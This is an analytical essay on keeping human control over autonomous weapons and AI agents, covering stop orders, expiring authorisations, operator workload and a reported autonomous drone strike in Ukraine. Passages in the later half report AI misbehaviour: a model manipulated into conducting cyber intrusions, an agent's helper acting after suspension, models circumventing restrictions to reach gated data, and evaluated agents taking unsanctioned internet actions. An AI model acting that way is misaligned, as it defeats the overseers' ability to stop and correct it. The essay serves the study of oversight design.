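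The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven object that autonomous weapons can't adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood replies that international law doesn't require weapons to do this. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't call it back if a civilian turns out to be inside, but still controls it and has to consider that risk beforehand. Wood's argument assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses. It also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since people must keep ultimate control over the program.

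This is a good argument that someone is responsible for the strike, but it doesn't give anyone a way to prevent one. A grenade explodes within seconds, so the situation has little time to change, whereas with the munitions it has 40 minutes. Wood accepts that the precautions will probably have to grow as the distance and time between launch and impact increase.

### Limits that leave less to foresee

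The main objection to relying on any of these proposals without a live link is that people who write guidance in advance can't foresee what live feedback would reveal. In the Falklands War of 1982, British troops attacked Goose Green under a detailed, phased plan that Devitt says nearly led to disaster. According to Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for the US Army, the plan underestimated the Argentine defenders, and poor communications made it hard for the British to judge their progress. The British won, but with heavy losses. Soldiers can at least depart from a bad plan when they see it failing.

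The reply is that tight limits on time and place leave less to foresee. (US policy on autonomous weapons also calls for such limits.) A simple model shows how much they can help. Let *λ* be the average number of unforeseen arrivals per square km per hour, such as a bus or a family on foot. In an area *A* open to attack for a time *T*, the expected number of arrivals is *λAT*. If they come independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

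1 − e^(−*λAT*).

If the commander should expect two such arrivals in the whole area during the 40 minutes, the chance of at least one is 86%. Suppose the commander instead opens one quarter of the area at a time, for ten minutes each, and sends all 12 munitions there. Each quarter is a quarter of the ground and is open for a quarter of the time, so the expected number of arrivals in it while it is open is 2/16, or 0.125, and the chance of at least one is 12%. Over all four quarters, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance is 39%. The munitions still spend the same search time on each square km.

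This works only if the commander gets up-to-date feedback on each quarter between the short attacks, before opening it, because people can walk into a closed quarter and still be there when it opens. Real arrivals also cluster, because people who flee a village tend to take the same road at the same time. A launcher can also drive out of a quarter before the munitions get there.

Guidance written in advance is most likely to be enough for a short attack where few people can appear, such as a torpedo's run at a warship in open sea. A commander authorising a 40-minute search of inhabited land has to foresee much more. The commander therefore needs live feedback and a way to send revisions, or should authorise less at a time.

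### When a revision arrives and is still wrong

The order that closed the north-east quarter may be based on outdated information. Suppose a patrol saw the civilians at minute 12, the commander heard at minute 15 and the revised order reached the munitions at minute 18. By then the sighting is six minutes old. In that time, people walking at 5 km/h would have moved 500 m, and people in cars at 60 km/h would have moved 6 km, which is more than the 5 km width of the closed quarter. Munitions that obey the new order could still meet them in the open part of the area. To be safe, the commander has to extend the closed zone by the distance the civilians could have travelled, which here may mean closing the whole area.

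The order may also reach only some of the munitions. If each has a 95% chance of receiving it, and the chances are independent, all 12 will receive it only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). A partial update can make matters worse if the software divides unsearched ground among the munitions, because those still following the old order may move into the quarter that the others have just left.

People can also end up with different understandings of the same situation. Madison and colleagues describe the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where scattered units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings and misunderstood one another. A US A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

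Conflicts between orders are harder to spot, because each order may be sensible by itself. Suppose the original order allowed a munition to attack at once if a launcher was about to fire, and the revision requires approval for every dive. The munition must request approval if the newer order takes precedence, but it may attack at once if a specific rule takes precedence over a general one. A cautious designer would permit only what both orders permit, so the munition would request approval, and the launcher might fire in the meantime. Under this rule, a commander who wants to reopen the north-east quarter has to cancel the order that closed it, since a new order alone cannot widen what the old one allows.

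### Version numbers, acknowledgement and read-back

If every order has a version number, a munition can ignore version 2 when it arrives after version 3. The operator can also see which munitions are still flying under version 1. This works only if one headquarters issues the numbers, because two could send different orders that are both called version 3. The order with the highest number also may not be based on the best information. An officer with a satellite image from before the launch could issue version 3 at minute 20 and reopen the quarter that version 2 closed. Each order should therefore include the time of the observation it is based on as well as the time of issue.

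The operator learns that an order has arrived when the munition sends back an acknowledgement, and the radio can repeat the order until it receives one. With one repeat, each munition's chance of receiving the order rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance that all 12 receive it rises from 54% to 97%. These figures don't hold under jamming, because a munition that missed the first message will probably miss the second for the same reason. Acknowledgements can also get lost, and on the operator's screen a munition that received the order but can't reply looks the same as one that never received it. More replies can't remove the doubt completely, because the last one may always fail to arrive.

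An expiring authorisation limits the damage from a missed revision. If permission to attack lapses every five minutes, a munition that misses the revision can act on the old order for at most five more minutes. Each renewal has to carry the current version number, or it will extend the old order.

In a read-back, the recipient confirms that an order has arrived and repeats its content. Madison and colleagues describe two ways the US Army does this with people. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. A munition could do the equivalent of a confirmation brief by sending back the boundary it has stored, which would expose a mistyped coordinate. It could do the equivalent of a back brief by listing the vehicles it would now attack, and the operator might notice that the list included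 a crane.

An operator who spends 15 seconds on each munition's read-back needs three minutes to read 12. Software can compare the stored boundaries with the order and show the operator only the mismatches, but a person still has to judge the list of vehicles.

A system can read back a boundary correctly even if the order is wrong or incomplete. The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story repeated its limits correctly but later exceeded one of them, because nobody had settled what it should do if no answer came. A commander can ask about that case during the read-back. An AI agent can also acknowledge an order and then carry on as before, so the operator has to check that the munitions have left the north-east quarter.

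## How a stop order works

A stop order travels over the same radio link as a revised boundary. Besides a working link, it requires someone with authority to stop the attack to send the order, the munition to authenticate it, and a mechanism on board to block the attack. The munition then has to do something harmless instead, and the operator needs evidence that it did.

### From the button to the safe state

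In the invented mission, one munition has begun its dive on a vehicle that resembles the wrecked crane. If the operator needed the commander's consent to abort, the munition might hit before the two finished talking. It therefore makes sense to let several people stop an attack but only a few restart one, since a careless restart may kill someone, which is worse than losing a target through a needless stop. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a 2026 opinion article on military systems, argues that restoring a system's authority takes as much discipline as withdrawing it, because restarting a program doesn't show that anyone understands the fault. It adds that anyone authorized to suspend an operation needs access to the stop mechanism and a rehearsed recovery procedure, as well as written authority.

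The munition must also check who sent the order, or an enemy could ground all 12 with one forged message. Usually the transmitter computes a short code from the order and a secret key, and the munition, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A serial number in the order lets the munition reject a genuine stop order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. Because of these checks, a munition with a corrupted key will also reject genuine orders.

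If a stop order is an input to the same software that mistook a crane for a launcher, stopping the attack depends on that software handling the order correctly. A separate switch that cuts power to the munition's fuse works however the software has classified the target. But a munition that dives without exploding still hits the ground at speed, so the order must also reach the steering.

The munition might then circle, fly to a recovery point or crash in an empty field that the commander chose before launch. Makers of some loitering munitions, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade, advertise a "wave-off", which lets an operator break off a dive and send the munition back to circling. The operator should then mark the crane as off limits, since the munition still has its warhead and the same description of a launcher. A wave-off also requires someone to be watching, but Sari (2026) lists the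 Israeli Harpy and Harop loitering munitions among weapons that can engage without operator input.

### Two defaults

If it receives no message, a system under a veto keeps operating, while one under an expiring authorisation stops. The two behave much the same as long as the link works and the operator is alert.

Suppose the operator renews permission for five minutes at minute 8, and jamming cuts the link at minute 10. The munitions hold fire from minute 13, after three minutes without supervision. If the operator instead had a veto, the munitions could keep attacking until the mission's limit at minute 40, after 30 minutes without supervision.

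| After the link fails | Veto | Expiring authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| A munition finds another crane | It attacks | It attacks only until minute 13 |
| A munition finds a real launcher | It attacks | The launcher escapes after minute 13 |
| The operator learns of a ceasefire | The attacks continue | The attacks end at minute 13 |

An expiring authorisation also accidentally stops missions that should continue. With renewals every five minutes, a 40-minute mission needs seven renewals. If each has a 95% chance of reaching a given munition, independently of the others, the munition receives all seven only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Sending each renewal twice raises this to 98%, except under jamming.

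Which default does less damage depends on the mission. Let *p* be the share of attacks that would be wrong, *W* the harm done by a wrong attack and *M* the cost of missing a right one. Once the link is down, a veto costs *pW* per attack on average, and an authorisation that has lapsed costs (1 − *p*)*M*. The expiring authorisation is better when

*W* / *M* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If 10% of attacks would be wrong, stopping when the link fails is better only if a wrong attack is more than nine times as bad as a missed one. If 1% would be wrong, a wrong attack must be more than 99 times as bad. Stopping may well be better for a weapon searching for launchers near a village. It may not be better for an interceptor that shoots down drones over open fields, since a missed drone can kill people and a mistaken shot probably hits nothing. The comparison assumes that the share of wrong attacks stays the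 same when the link fails, but an enemy who jams the link may also put out decoys, which could raise that share.

The US rule that Firlej and Taeihagh describe also tends towards stopping when the link is down. If a weapon can't complete an engagement as intended, it can't request human input without the link, so it has to end the attack.

### Oktenli's proposal

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, wants to build this default into the machine. His June 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy starts from a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers passed off their operation to an AI model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations. The model's own safeguards failed because the attackers had given it a false description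 of the task.

Oktenli would therefore have a mechanism outside the model decide, at the point of action, whether an action is authorised. He would prefer to anchor it in hardware that the AI doesn't control. An enemy who persuades the model to attack would still have to get past this mechanism, which isn't exposed to the enemy's argument.

The system would also have to pause for a limited time before a grave action and abort if approval did not arrive in that time. Oktenli argues that a system that acts by default can finish before anyone has reviewed what it is doing, which leaves the commander answerable for a decision that no human made.

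The need for human approval would rise with the stakes. A munition could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval, but a human would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also refer the decision to a human when trust in its inputs dropped, or when a proposed action didn't match its assessment. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

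Annett and Giordano likewise call for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, but they would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. These two principles conflict in a missile attack on a city, which is both grave and urgent.

Software engineers have proposed similar mechanisms for AI agents in general. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), an agent proposes an action, and a separate "governor" agent decides whether policy allows it and signs the verdict. Another layer then issues a token tied to that verdict, which is a digital permit with a stated scope and time limit. Just before the agent acts, a simple checkpoint program without AI verifies the token and logs the action. For the invented mission, a token might permit munition 7 to make one attack in one grid square before minute 12. The scheme depends on every action passing through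 the checkpoint, which the book treats as a testable claim.

The checkpoint in *Faramesh* (2026) can only permit, defer or deny an action. A deferred action stays on hold until, for example, a human approves it. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) goes further and requires the software to re-establish its authority before every action, using current and reliable information. If any is missing, the software halts instead of filling the gap with a default. A drone that loses its satellite position would therefore lose its permission to attack, even if its last token was valid for another three minutes.

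Oktenli reports no tests of his proposal, which has two weaknesses. First, the checkpoint may depend on the AI for its facts. Like the Glass Box tests, it can check position and time but needs another sensor or a person to tell a crane from a launcher. Second, Oktenli warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. The Breaking Defense article raises the same objection to asking for approval only at the final strike.

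### Rockets that destroy themselves on command

Rocket ranges have long kept the stop separate from the system it stops. A rocket that veers off course may reach a town, so a safety official can end its flight by radio. The US rules for commercial launches in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) show how much engineering this takes:

- The destruct system had to work independently of the rocket's other systems, so that their failure couldn't disable it.
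- No single fault could be enough to disable the system, or to set it off in a way that endangered the public.
- The receiver had to work, in nearly all directions, with a signal 12 decibels below normal, which is about a sixteenth of the power.
- The rocket had to receive a command to arm the system before it would accept one to destroy itself.
- On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the official had to be able to shut down the engines first, without destroying anything.

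Launch crews also had to arm the destruct system before arming the engine ignition circuits. A similar interlock on a loitering munition would prevent a launch until the stop mechanism had passed its checks.

The destruct system needed a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a confidence level of 95%. Regulators accepted a prediction because proving that figure by trials alone would take 2,995 successes in a row, according to the formula used earlier for finding wrong strikes, and each full trial destroys the hardware. The ground equipment that sends the command had to meet the same figure. A stop needs both parts to work, so their combined reliability is about 0.998.

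FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a more recent draft from the US aviation regulator, ties the required reliability of a destruct system to the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. Above 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures, the launch needs a "highly reliable" system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.900 is enough, and below 0.001 the rules don't require a destruct system. The draft also counts accidental destruction of a healthy rocket as a failure.

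The lower standard would offer poor protection when munitions are used in a group. If each of the 12 munitions has a 0.900 probability of obeying a stop order, and their failures are independent, the probability that all 12 obey is only 28%. If each has a 0.999 probability, it is 99%.

The military's version of these rules, the Range Safety Group's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard*, covers US test sites such as White Sands and Yuma Proving Ground. In combat, unlike at a test range, an enemy may try to jam the destruct command or kill the person who sends it.

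### Mines that expire

Some mines stop working without a communications link. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, requires this of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, called self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs out permanently. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

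Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10% of the time, the most its limit allows, the back-up can fail at most 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless troops keep them in a marked, monitored area, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out, and clear them before leaving. The protocol therefore allows continuous human supervision as an alternative to automatic expiry for these mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

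The United Nations' official status record for the treaty, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), lists 106 parties and gives December 1998 as the date it came into force. These states have therefore already accepted that some weapons must stop working without an order. But a mine that stops working after a month mainly spares people who return to the land later, and the limit doesn't protect someone who steps on the mine on the second day. Applying the same principle to a munition that searches for 40 minutes requires a time limit set in minutes.

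### Why "off" is not always safe

If a stop order cuts a drone's engine over a town, the drone falls on the town. For civil aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propulsion system* (2025) requires a design in which the failure of a part doesn't prevent continued safe flight and landing. If designers can't ensure that, they have to minimise the hazard. A military drone also has to be able to land safely after a stop order, so it needs fuel for the trip home, a place to land and a way to navigate there when the enemy is jamming satellite signals.

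NASA (2023) describes destruct systems as "fail-destruct" as opposed to fail-safe. Designers of uncrewed rockets worry mainly that the system won't fire when it must. With astronauts on board, an accidental firing would defeat the escape system meant to save them. NASA therefore requires that no combination of two faults can set off the destruct system when firing it would kill the crew. A destruct charge is a suitable way to stop a rocket over the ocean, but not a drone carrying wounded soldiers.

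Stopping a missile-defence weapon is harder still, because the enemy can attack while it is off. Sari's list also includes Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns that protect ships and can fire without operator input. If a sailor switches one off because it is tracking a friendly aircraft, it won't fire at a missile that arrives ten seconds later. A narrower order would block fire only in the direction of the aircraft, and the crew could take over the rest by hand or have another ship cover the gap. The commander has to arrange that cover before stopping a weapon that protects people.

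### Software that has handed on its work

The software most worth stopping may run outside any single munition. *Defining Autonomy*, a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software already in use in Ukraine and Russia that selects targets and directs force. Such software can assign targets and sequence fires across hundreds of platforms, according to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026). If one drone were grounded, the software could still assign its target to another.

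An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical logistics agent with a similar problem. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the agent's authority to redirect military shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but the agent has already handed part of the work to a helper program, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

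The interface may have correctly shown that the main program had stopped, but the helper still had a valid password and a queue of jobs. This can happen without the agent resisting. The number of helpers can also grow quickly. If an agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of the new ones starts three more, 39 helpers are running. If a stop order has a 99% chance of reaching each helper, independently of the others, it has only a 68% chance of reaching all 39.

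*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) offers a formal test for this. In simplified notation, let *F*(*a*) be the set of all feasible ways to carry out an action *a*, and *B*(*v*) the set of ways that a veto *v* would block. If *F*(*a*) is not empty, the veto has full coverage only when

*F*(*a*) ⊆ *B*(*v*).

In the logistics case, *F*(*a*) and *B*(*v*) both contain the main interface, but only *F*(*a*) contains the separate service. Blocking most routes isn't enough if the helper can still use another.

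Listing the routes is the difficult part, because an agent may find one that its designers overlooked. Eurasia Review's article reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described such behaviour by its Claude models, which had worked around restrictions to reach gated data during evaluations and internal use. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The operator can stop the helpers more easily at a point they all have to pass. If every change to a shipment needs a fresh token from one checkpoint, the operator can stop all 39 helpers by setting the checkpoint to refuse requests. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* adds that a program should not inherit its authority to act, so a helper couldn't rely on permission its parent once had. However, the checkpoint becomes a target, and its failure halts all the deliveries.

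Revoking permission also doesn't undo what has already happened. A lorry that left an hour ago needs a new order, and a half-finished change may have removed ammunition from one unit's delivery without assigning it to another. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* therefore lets a halted system return to its last consistent state. That works for a database, but someone still has to telephone the lorry driver with the new order.

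A real incident shows the same limit. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. The institute had enabled internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. After staff detected unusual data transfers, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, ending the run would not have removed it. The institute found no resulting harm.

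### Checking that the stop worked

An operator who trusts the system's own confirmation can make the same mistake as the logistics operator. Eurasia Review's article calls for records that the AI cannot change, taken from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register effects. In the logistics case, the operator would compare the interface's confirmation with the helper's activity log and the depot's list of departures. If a lorry leaves under a new order after the stop, the stop has failed, even if the interface confirmed it.

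A radar track or another drone's camera could show a munition breaking off its dive and flying to the recovery point. If a munition stops transmitting, the operator can't tell whether it is holding fire or still searching for a target.

An authorisation that expires lets the commander work out when permission to fire ended, even if the munitions don't reply. If the last renewal ran out at minute 13, every munition should be holding fire after that. This assumes that their clocks and software worked correctly, so a commander sending troops into the area would still want to see where the munitions are.

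The article also distinguishes a proven failure to stop from missing evidence. If the logs are unavailable, nobody has shown whether control works or has failed. In that case, the article recommends reducing the system's permissions in proportion to the risk and moving it to a safer mode that its operators have already tested. Otherwise an organisation could keep running a dangerous system because it can't prove that anything is wrong.

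### Jamming a system that stops by default

The main drawback of an expiring authorisation is that an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link. A jammer may be cheaper than a missile, and in the invented mission, jamming would save the launchers after minute 13. Oktenli doesn't discuss jamming, but he argues that slowing machines to human speed gives the advantage to an enemy who won't do the same. A system that waits for an approval it can't receive has a similar problem.

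One reply is that the enemy also benefits from jamming a system that relies on a veto. If the munitions keep attacking without supervision, the enemy can cut the link and then park decoys beside a school. Jamming is also risky for the enemy, because a jammer has to transmit, which reveals its position.

Designers can also let a munition that loses its permission to attack keep searching, move to where the link works and request permission again. Enemy jamming then only delays the attack, at least until the munition runs low on fuel. Launch engineers' methods also help, since a receiver that can work with a sixteenth of the normal signal power is harder to jam. A second link on another frequency gives the operator another way to reach the munition, although a strong enough jammer can still block both.

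A commander who expects jamming can grant permission that lasts longer but has tighter limits. For example, the munitions might be allowed to attack for 15 minutes in an empty valley but need approval for each dive near the village. This reduces protection in the valley, where a wrong attack is less likely to kill anyone.

None of these replies helps much when a ship is under missile attack, because the crew could die if their defences stop firing when jammed. A veto is the better default there, provided the gun fires only at fast objects approaching the ship and the crew can switch it off from on board. Connecting the crew's controls to the gun by cable also means there is no radio link for a distant jammer to block.

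## Why a stop order can come too late

In the invented mission, one camera shows the wrecked crane while another munition is already diving on a similar vehicle. A stop order can come too late even if the link works, the operator is watching and the munition can break off its dive.

### Six steps in one dive

Six steps separate the start of the dive from the munition turning away. The times below are invented.

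| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detect: the munition's camera gets a clear view of the vehicle | 2 |
| Report: the picture reaches the operator's screen | 1 |
| Notice: the operator finds the right video feed and sees a crane | 6 |
| Decide: the operator chooses to abort | 10 |
| Transmit: the order reaches the munition | 1 |
| Take effect: the munition checks the order and turns away | 1 |
| Total | 21 |

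The order works only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(report) + *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(effect) < *T*,

where *T* is the time left before the munition can no longer avoid the impact. A real munition needs some height to pull out of a dive, but suppose this one can turn away until the last instant. Its dive takes 15 seconds, so *T* is 15 and the order takes effect six seconds after the explosion.

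Now suppose the munition shows the operator its target for 15 seconds before it starts to dive. The operator then has 30 seconds of warning before impact and can finish the same six steps with nine seconds to spare.

The first attempt would have failed even with faster electronics, because the equipment accounts for only five of the 21 seconds and the operator's 16 are already more than the dive allows. The second attempt succeeds by only nine seconds. If the operator takes 20 seconds to decide instead of ten, the total rises to 31 and the order fails again. Designers therefore need to test slow decisions as well as average ones.

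### One operator and 12 munitions

The operator also has other munitions to watch. Suppose each needs 16 seconds of attention every three minutes, for a dive or a routine check. If *N* is the number of munitions, *s* the seconds each request takes and *I* the interval between requests from one munition, the share of the operator's time they take is

*ρ* = *Ns* / *I*.

Eight munitions take 8 × 16 / 180, or 71%, of the operator's time. Twelve take 107%, because they create 192 seconds of work every three minutes and the operator can do only 180. The backlog therefore grows by 12 seconds every three minutes. It reaches 160 seconds after 40 minutes and would keep growing in a longer mission.

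*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate that ten robots learning to handle objects would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the object. According to the paper, these averages do not set an upper limit on how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

Waiting is the more serious problem for a stop order. If requests arrive at random and the operator takes them in turn, queueing theory gives an average wait of

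*ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*).

For eight munitions, the wait is about 20 seconds, which brings the total from 21 seconds to 41. A 30-second warning leaves nine seconds to spare for one munition but is too short for eight. An order misses the deadline if it has to wait longer than those nine seconds.

| Munitions | Operator's time taken | Average wait | Orders that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2 seconds | 9% |
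| 4 | 36% | 4 seconds | 21% |
| 8 | 71% | 20 seconds | 57% |
| 12 | 107% | Keeps growing | Rises towards 100% |

Software could put diving munitions ahead of routine checks in the operator's queue. This would shorten the wait for urgent cases, but two munitions may still dive at once. An overloaded operator can order all 12 munitions to hold fire, which takes no longer than stopping one. The operator then doesn't have to judge 12 targets separately, but the order stops correct attacks along with wrong ones.

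### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it as one measure of how much attention robots demand. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*.

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set minimum, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person spends on it before moving to the next. In the invented mission, *NT* is 164 seconds and *IT* is 16, so the fan-out is (164 + 16)/16, or 11.25. One operator could in theory manage at most 11 munitions. With 11, however, the operator is busy 98% of the time and most requests have to wait, so the fan-out is a poor guide to how many operators a mission needs.

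Another way to calculate fan-out is to divide activity time, the average interval between interactions with one machine, by interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026) used this method to choose fleet sizes for a study of inspection drones. In pilot tests, people took about 51 seconds to replan a drone's route, 38 to take manual control and five to check a drone taking off after charging. Each drone needed one of these interactions about every 263 seconds, and roughly half were take-off checks. These figures give a fan-out of about 9 to 12, depending on how the other half divides between replanning and manual control.

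Experiments have produced similar numbers. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates activity time to interaction time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task plateaued at about eight robots, with extra robots adding less and less. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to 12 robots.

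One person can supervise many more robots by commanding them in groups. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies by the US defence research agency DARPA showed that one person could supervise 100 air and ground robots, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. An hour of attention split among 100 robots is 36 seconds per robot, which may be enough to send a group somewhere but not to check every target it finds.

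Researchers disagree about whether fan-out is an upper limit on the number of robots an operator can manage. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes it as an attempt to predict an upper bound. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out, and that the order in which people attend to robots affects it. Its simulations measured how quickly robots surveyed an area, a task in which a robot that waits a minute for help loses only a minute of work. A diving munition would hit something within that minute.

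The formula also assumes that someone knows the neglect time. A munition that mistakes a crane for a launcher behaves normally, so the operator gets no sign that its performance has fallen below the minimum. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that it describes as more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

RBC-Ukraine, a news outlet, reports that two people would run ALITA, a planned Ukrainian air-defence system with 64 interceptor drones that fly at up to 450 km/h. An operator would give the final command to strike. If 32 interceptors needed one person's command at the same moment, and each command took five seconds, the last would wait 155 seconds and could fly 19 km in that time. Real raids may be easier to handle, since the interceptors would seldom all need a command at once.

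### When a correction is out of date

Delay can make a correction harmful. Suppose a drone has drifted 100 m east of its patrol line. Every ten seconds, the operator reads its reported distance from the line and orders it to move back that distance. If the report is current, one order returns the drone to the line.

If each report is ten seconds old, the operator is correcting the previous error. With *e*(*k*) as the drone's distance east of the line at step *k*, its next position is

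*e*(*k* + 1) = *e*(*k*) − *e*(*k* − 1).

If the first two readings both put the drone 100 m east of the line, its next positions are 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100 m. The first order brings it to the line, but the next report still shows the old 100 m, so the operator sends it 100 m too far west. If a village begins 80 m west of the line, this correction puts the drone over the village. The drone keeps swinging from side to side for as long as the operator follows the same rule. If the reports are 20 seconds old, the swings get larger, taking the drone 200 m to the west and later 400 m to the east.

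The operator can make smaller corrections. Ordering half the reported distance, with a ten-second delay, gives errors of 50, 0, −25, −25 and −12.5 m, and the drone eventually settles on the line, though more slowly than with a single accurate order. The operator can also wait for a report that shows the effect of the last order before sending another, or subtract moves already ordered from the reported error. Subtracting works as long as the drone carried out those moves and the wind hasn't moved it since.

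A late abort can do more harm than none, especially if the target turns out to be genuine. A munition diving at 50 m/s is 100 m from its target vehicle two seconds before impact, and turning it away at that point may bring it down on a nearby house. Designers have to decide how late a munition may still accept an abort and where it should go if it accepts one.

### When two automated sides respond to each other

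An enemy's automated system can further shorten the available time. Annett and Giordano warn that systems built for speed can enter cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, especially when the other side also has autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) compares this to a "flash crash", a sudden fall in market prices that automated trading can accelerate.

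The mechanism needs only two systems that each answer an attack with a slightly larger one. Let *g* be the size of a response relative to the attack it answers, *τ* the time each response takes and *R* the time between human reviews. Between two reviews, the size of the attacks is multiplied by

*g*^(*R*/*τ*).

If each response takes 30 seconds and is 10% larger than the last attack, the two sides exchange 20 responses in ten minutes. If nobody reviews the exchange until then, one that began with ten drones will have grown to 67 (10 × 1.1²⁰). With a review every two minutes, it would have grown to only 15 by the first review. The exchange could even begin with a sensor error that one side mistakes for an attack. Neither side's records would show a reckless decision, since every response was only slightly larger than the attack before it.

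Nobody can halt two armies at war the way an exchange can suspend trading for everyone in a market, but one side can damp the cycle by itself. If it answers each attack with one 20% smaller while the enemy still adds 10%, the attacks shrink by 12% with every pair of responses (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). A commander under fire may refuse to absorb heavier attacks than he returns. A cap on how many munitions the software may release before the next review is probably easier to accept.

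The warnings from Annett and Giordano and from Small Wars Journal are based on argument and include no example of such an escalation in a battle or wargame. The model also leaves out limits on ammunition and flight time. Drones that take half an hour to arrive give people time to review the situation, but cyberattacks and missile defences may not.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US Central Command claimed its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) reported the figure from official fact sheets and statements. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it at a briefing on 2 March, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Both reports therefore rely on the US military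 for the figure.

One thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds. People probably had much longer than that for each decision, because many teams worked in parallel. Caine described more than 100 aircraft launching in a single wave. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Caine also said that this set of targets had taken months, and in some cases years, to plan.

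When a target is prepared long in advance, people have time to check it, but the records can go out of date, as they had for the school in Minab. At the claimed pace, about 42 more strikes would have gone ahead during an hour's delay in spotting such an error. Only some would have relied on the same outdated records, but commanders would not have known which.

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says AI-assisted systems helped achieve this tempo but doesn't estimate how much they contributed. The US had struck large numbers of targets in earlier wars with less capable software, so the number of targets alone doesn't establish that AI was responsible. It also doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each strike.

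Caine quoted President Trump's final order as "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Trump probably meant that the campaign would go ahead, not that forces were forbidden to break off individual attacks.

### Drones that nobody could recall

If a weapon has no receiver, its point of no return is launch, because no later order can reach it. The people involved have to detect a problem, report it, notice the report and decide to stop the weapon before then.

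Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says ten quadcopters searched for and attacked targets near the town of Chasiv Yar without a person approving the attacks. He described this "Terminator mode" in a report published on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can choose and attack targets without human involvement.

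Small Wars Journal writes that the drones cut their communications link, while Homeland Security Newswire writes that they were cut off from it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all", which suggests that the drones attacked without a link by design, rather than because of enemy jamming. RBC-Ukraine reports that they flew three to five km in about ten minutes before the search mode switched on. If they had no link throughout, nobody could have called them off if Ukrainian soldiers had entered the area in that time.

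According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people later checked the results by flying piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". They saw the aftermath but not the attacks, and other weapons were also in use there. Kokhanovskyy's claim may well be true, but the public evidence for it is one developer's account.

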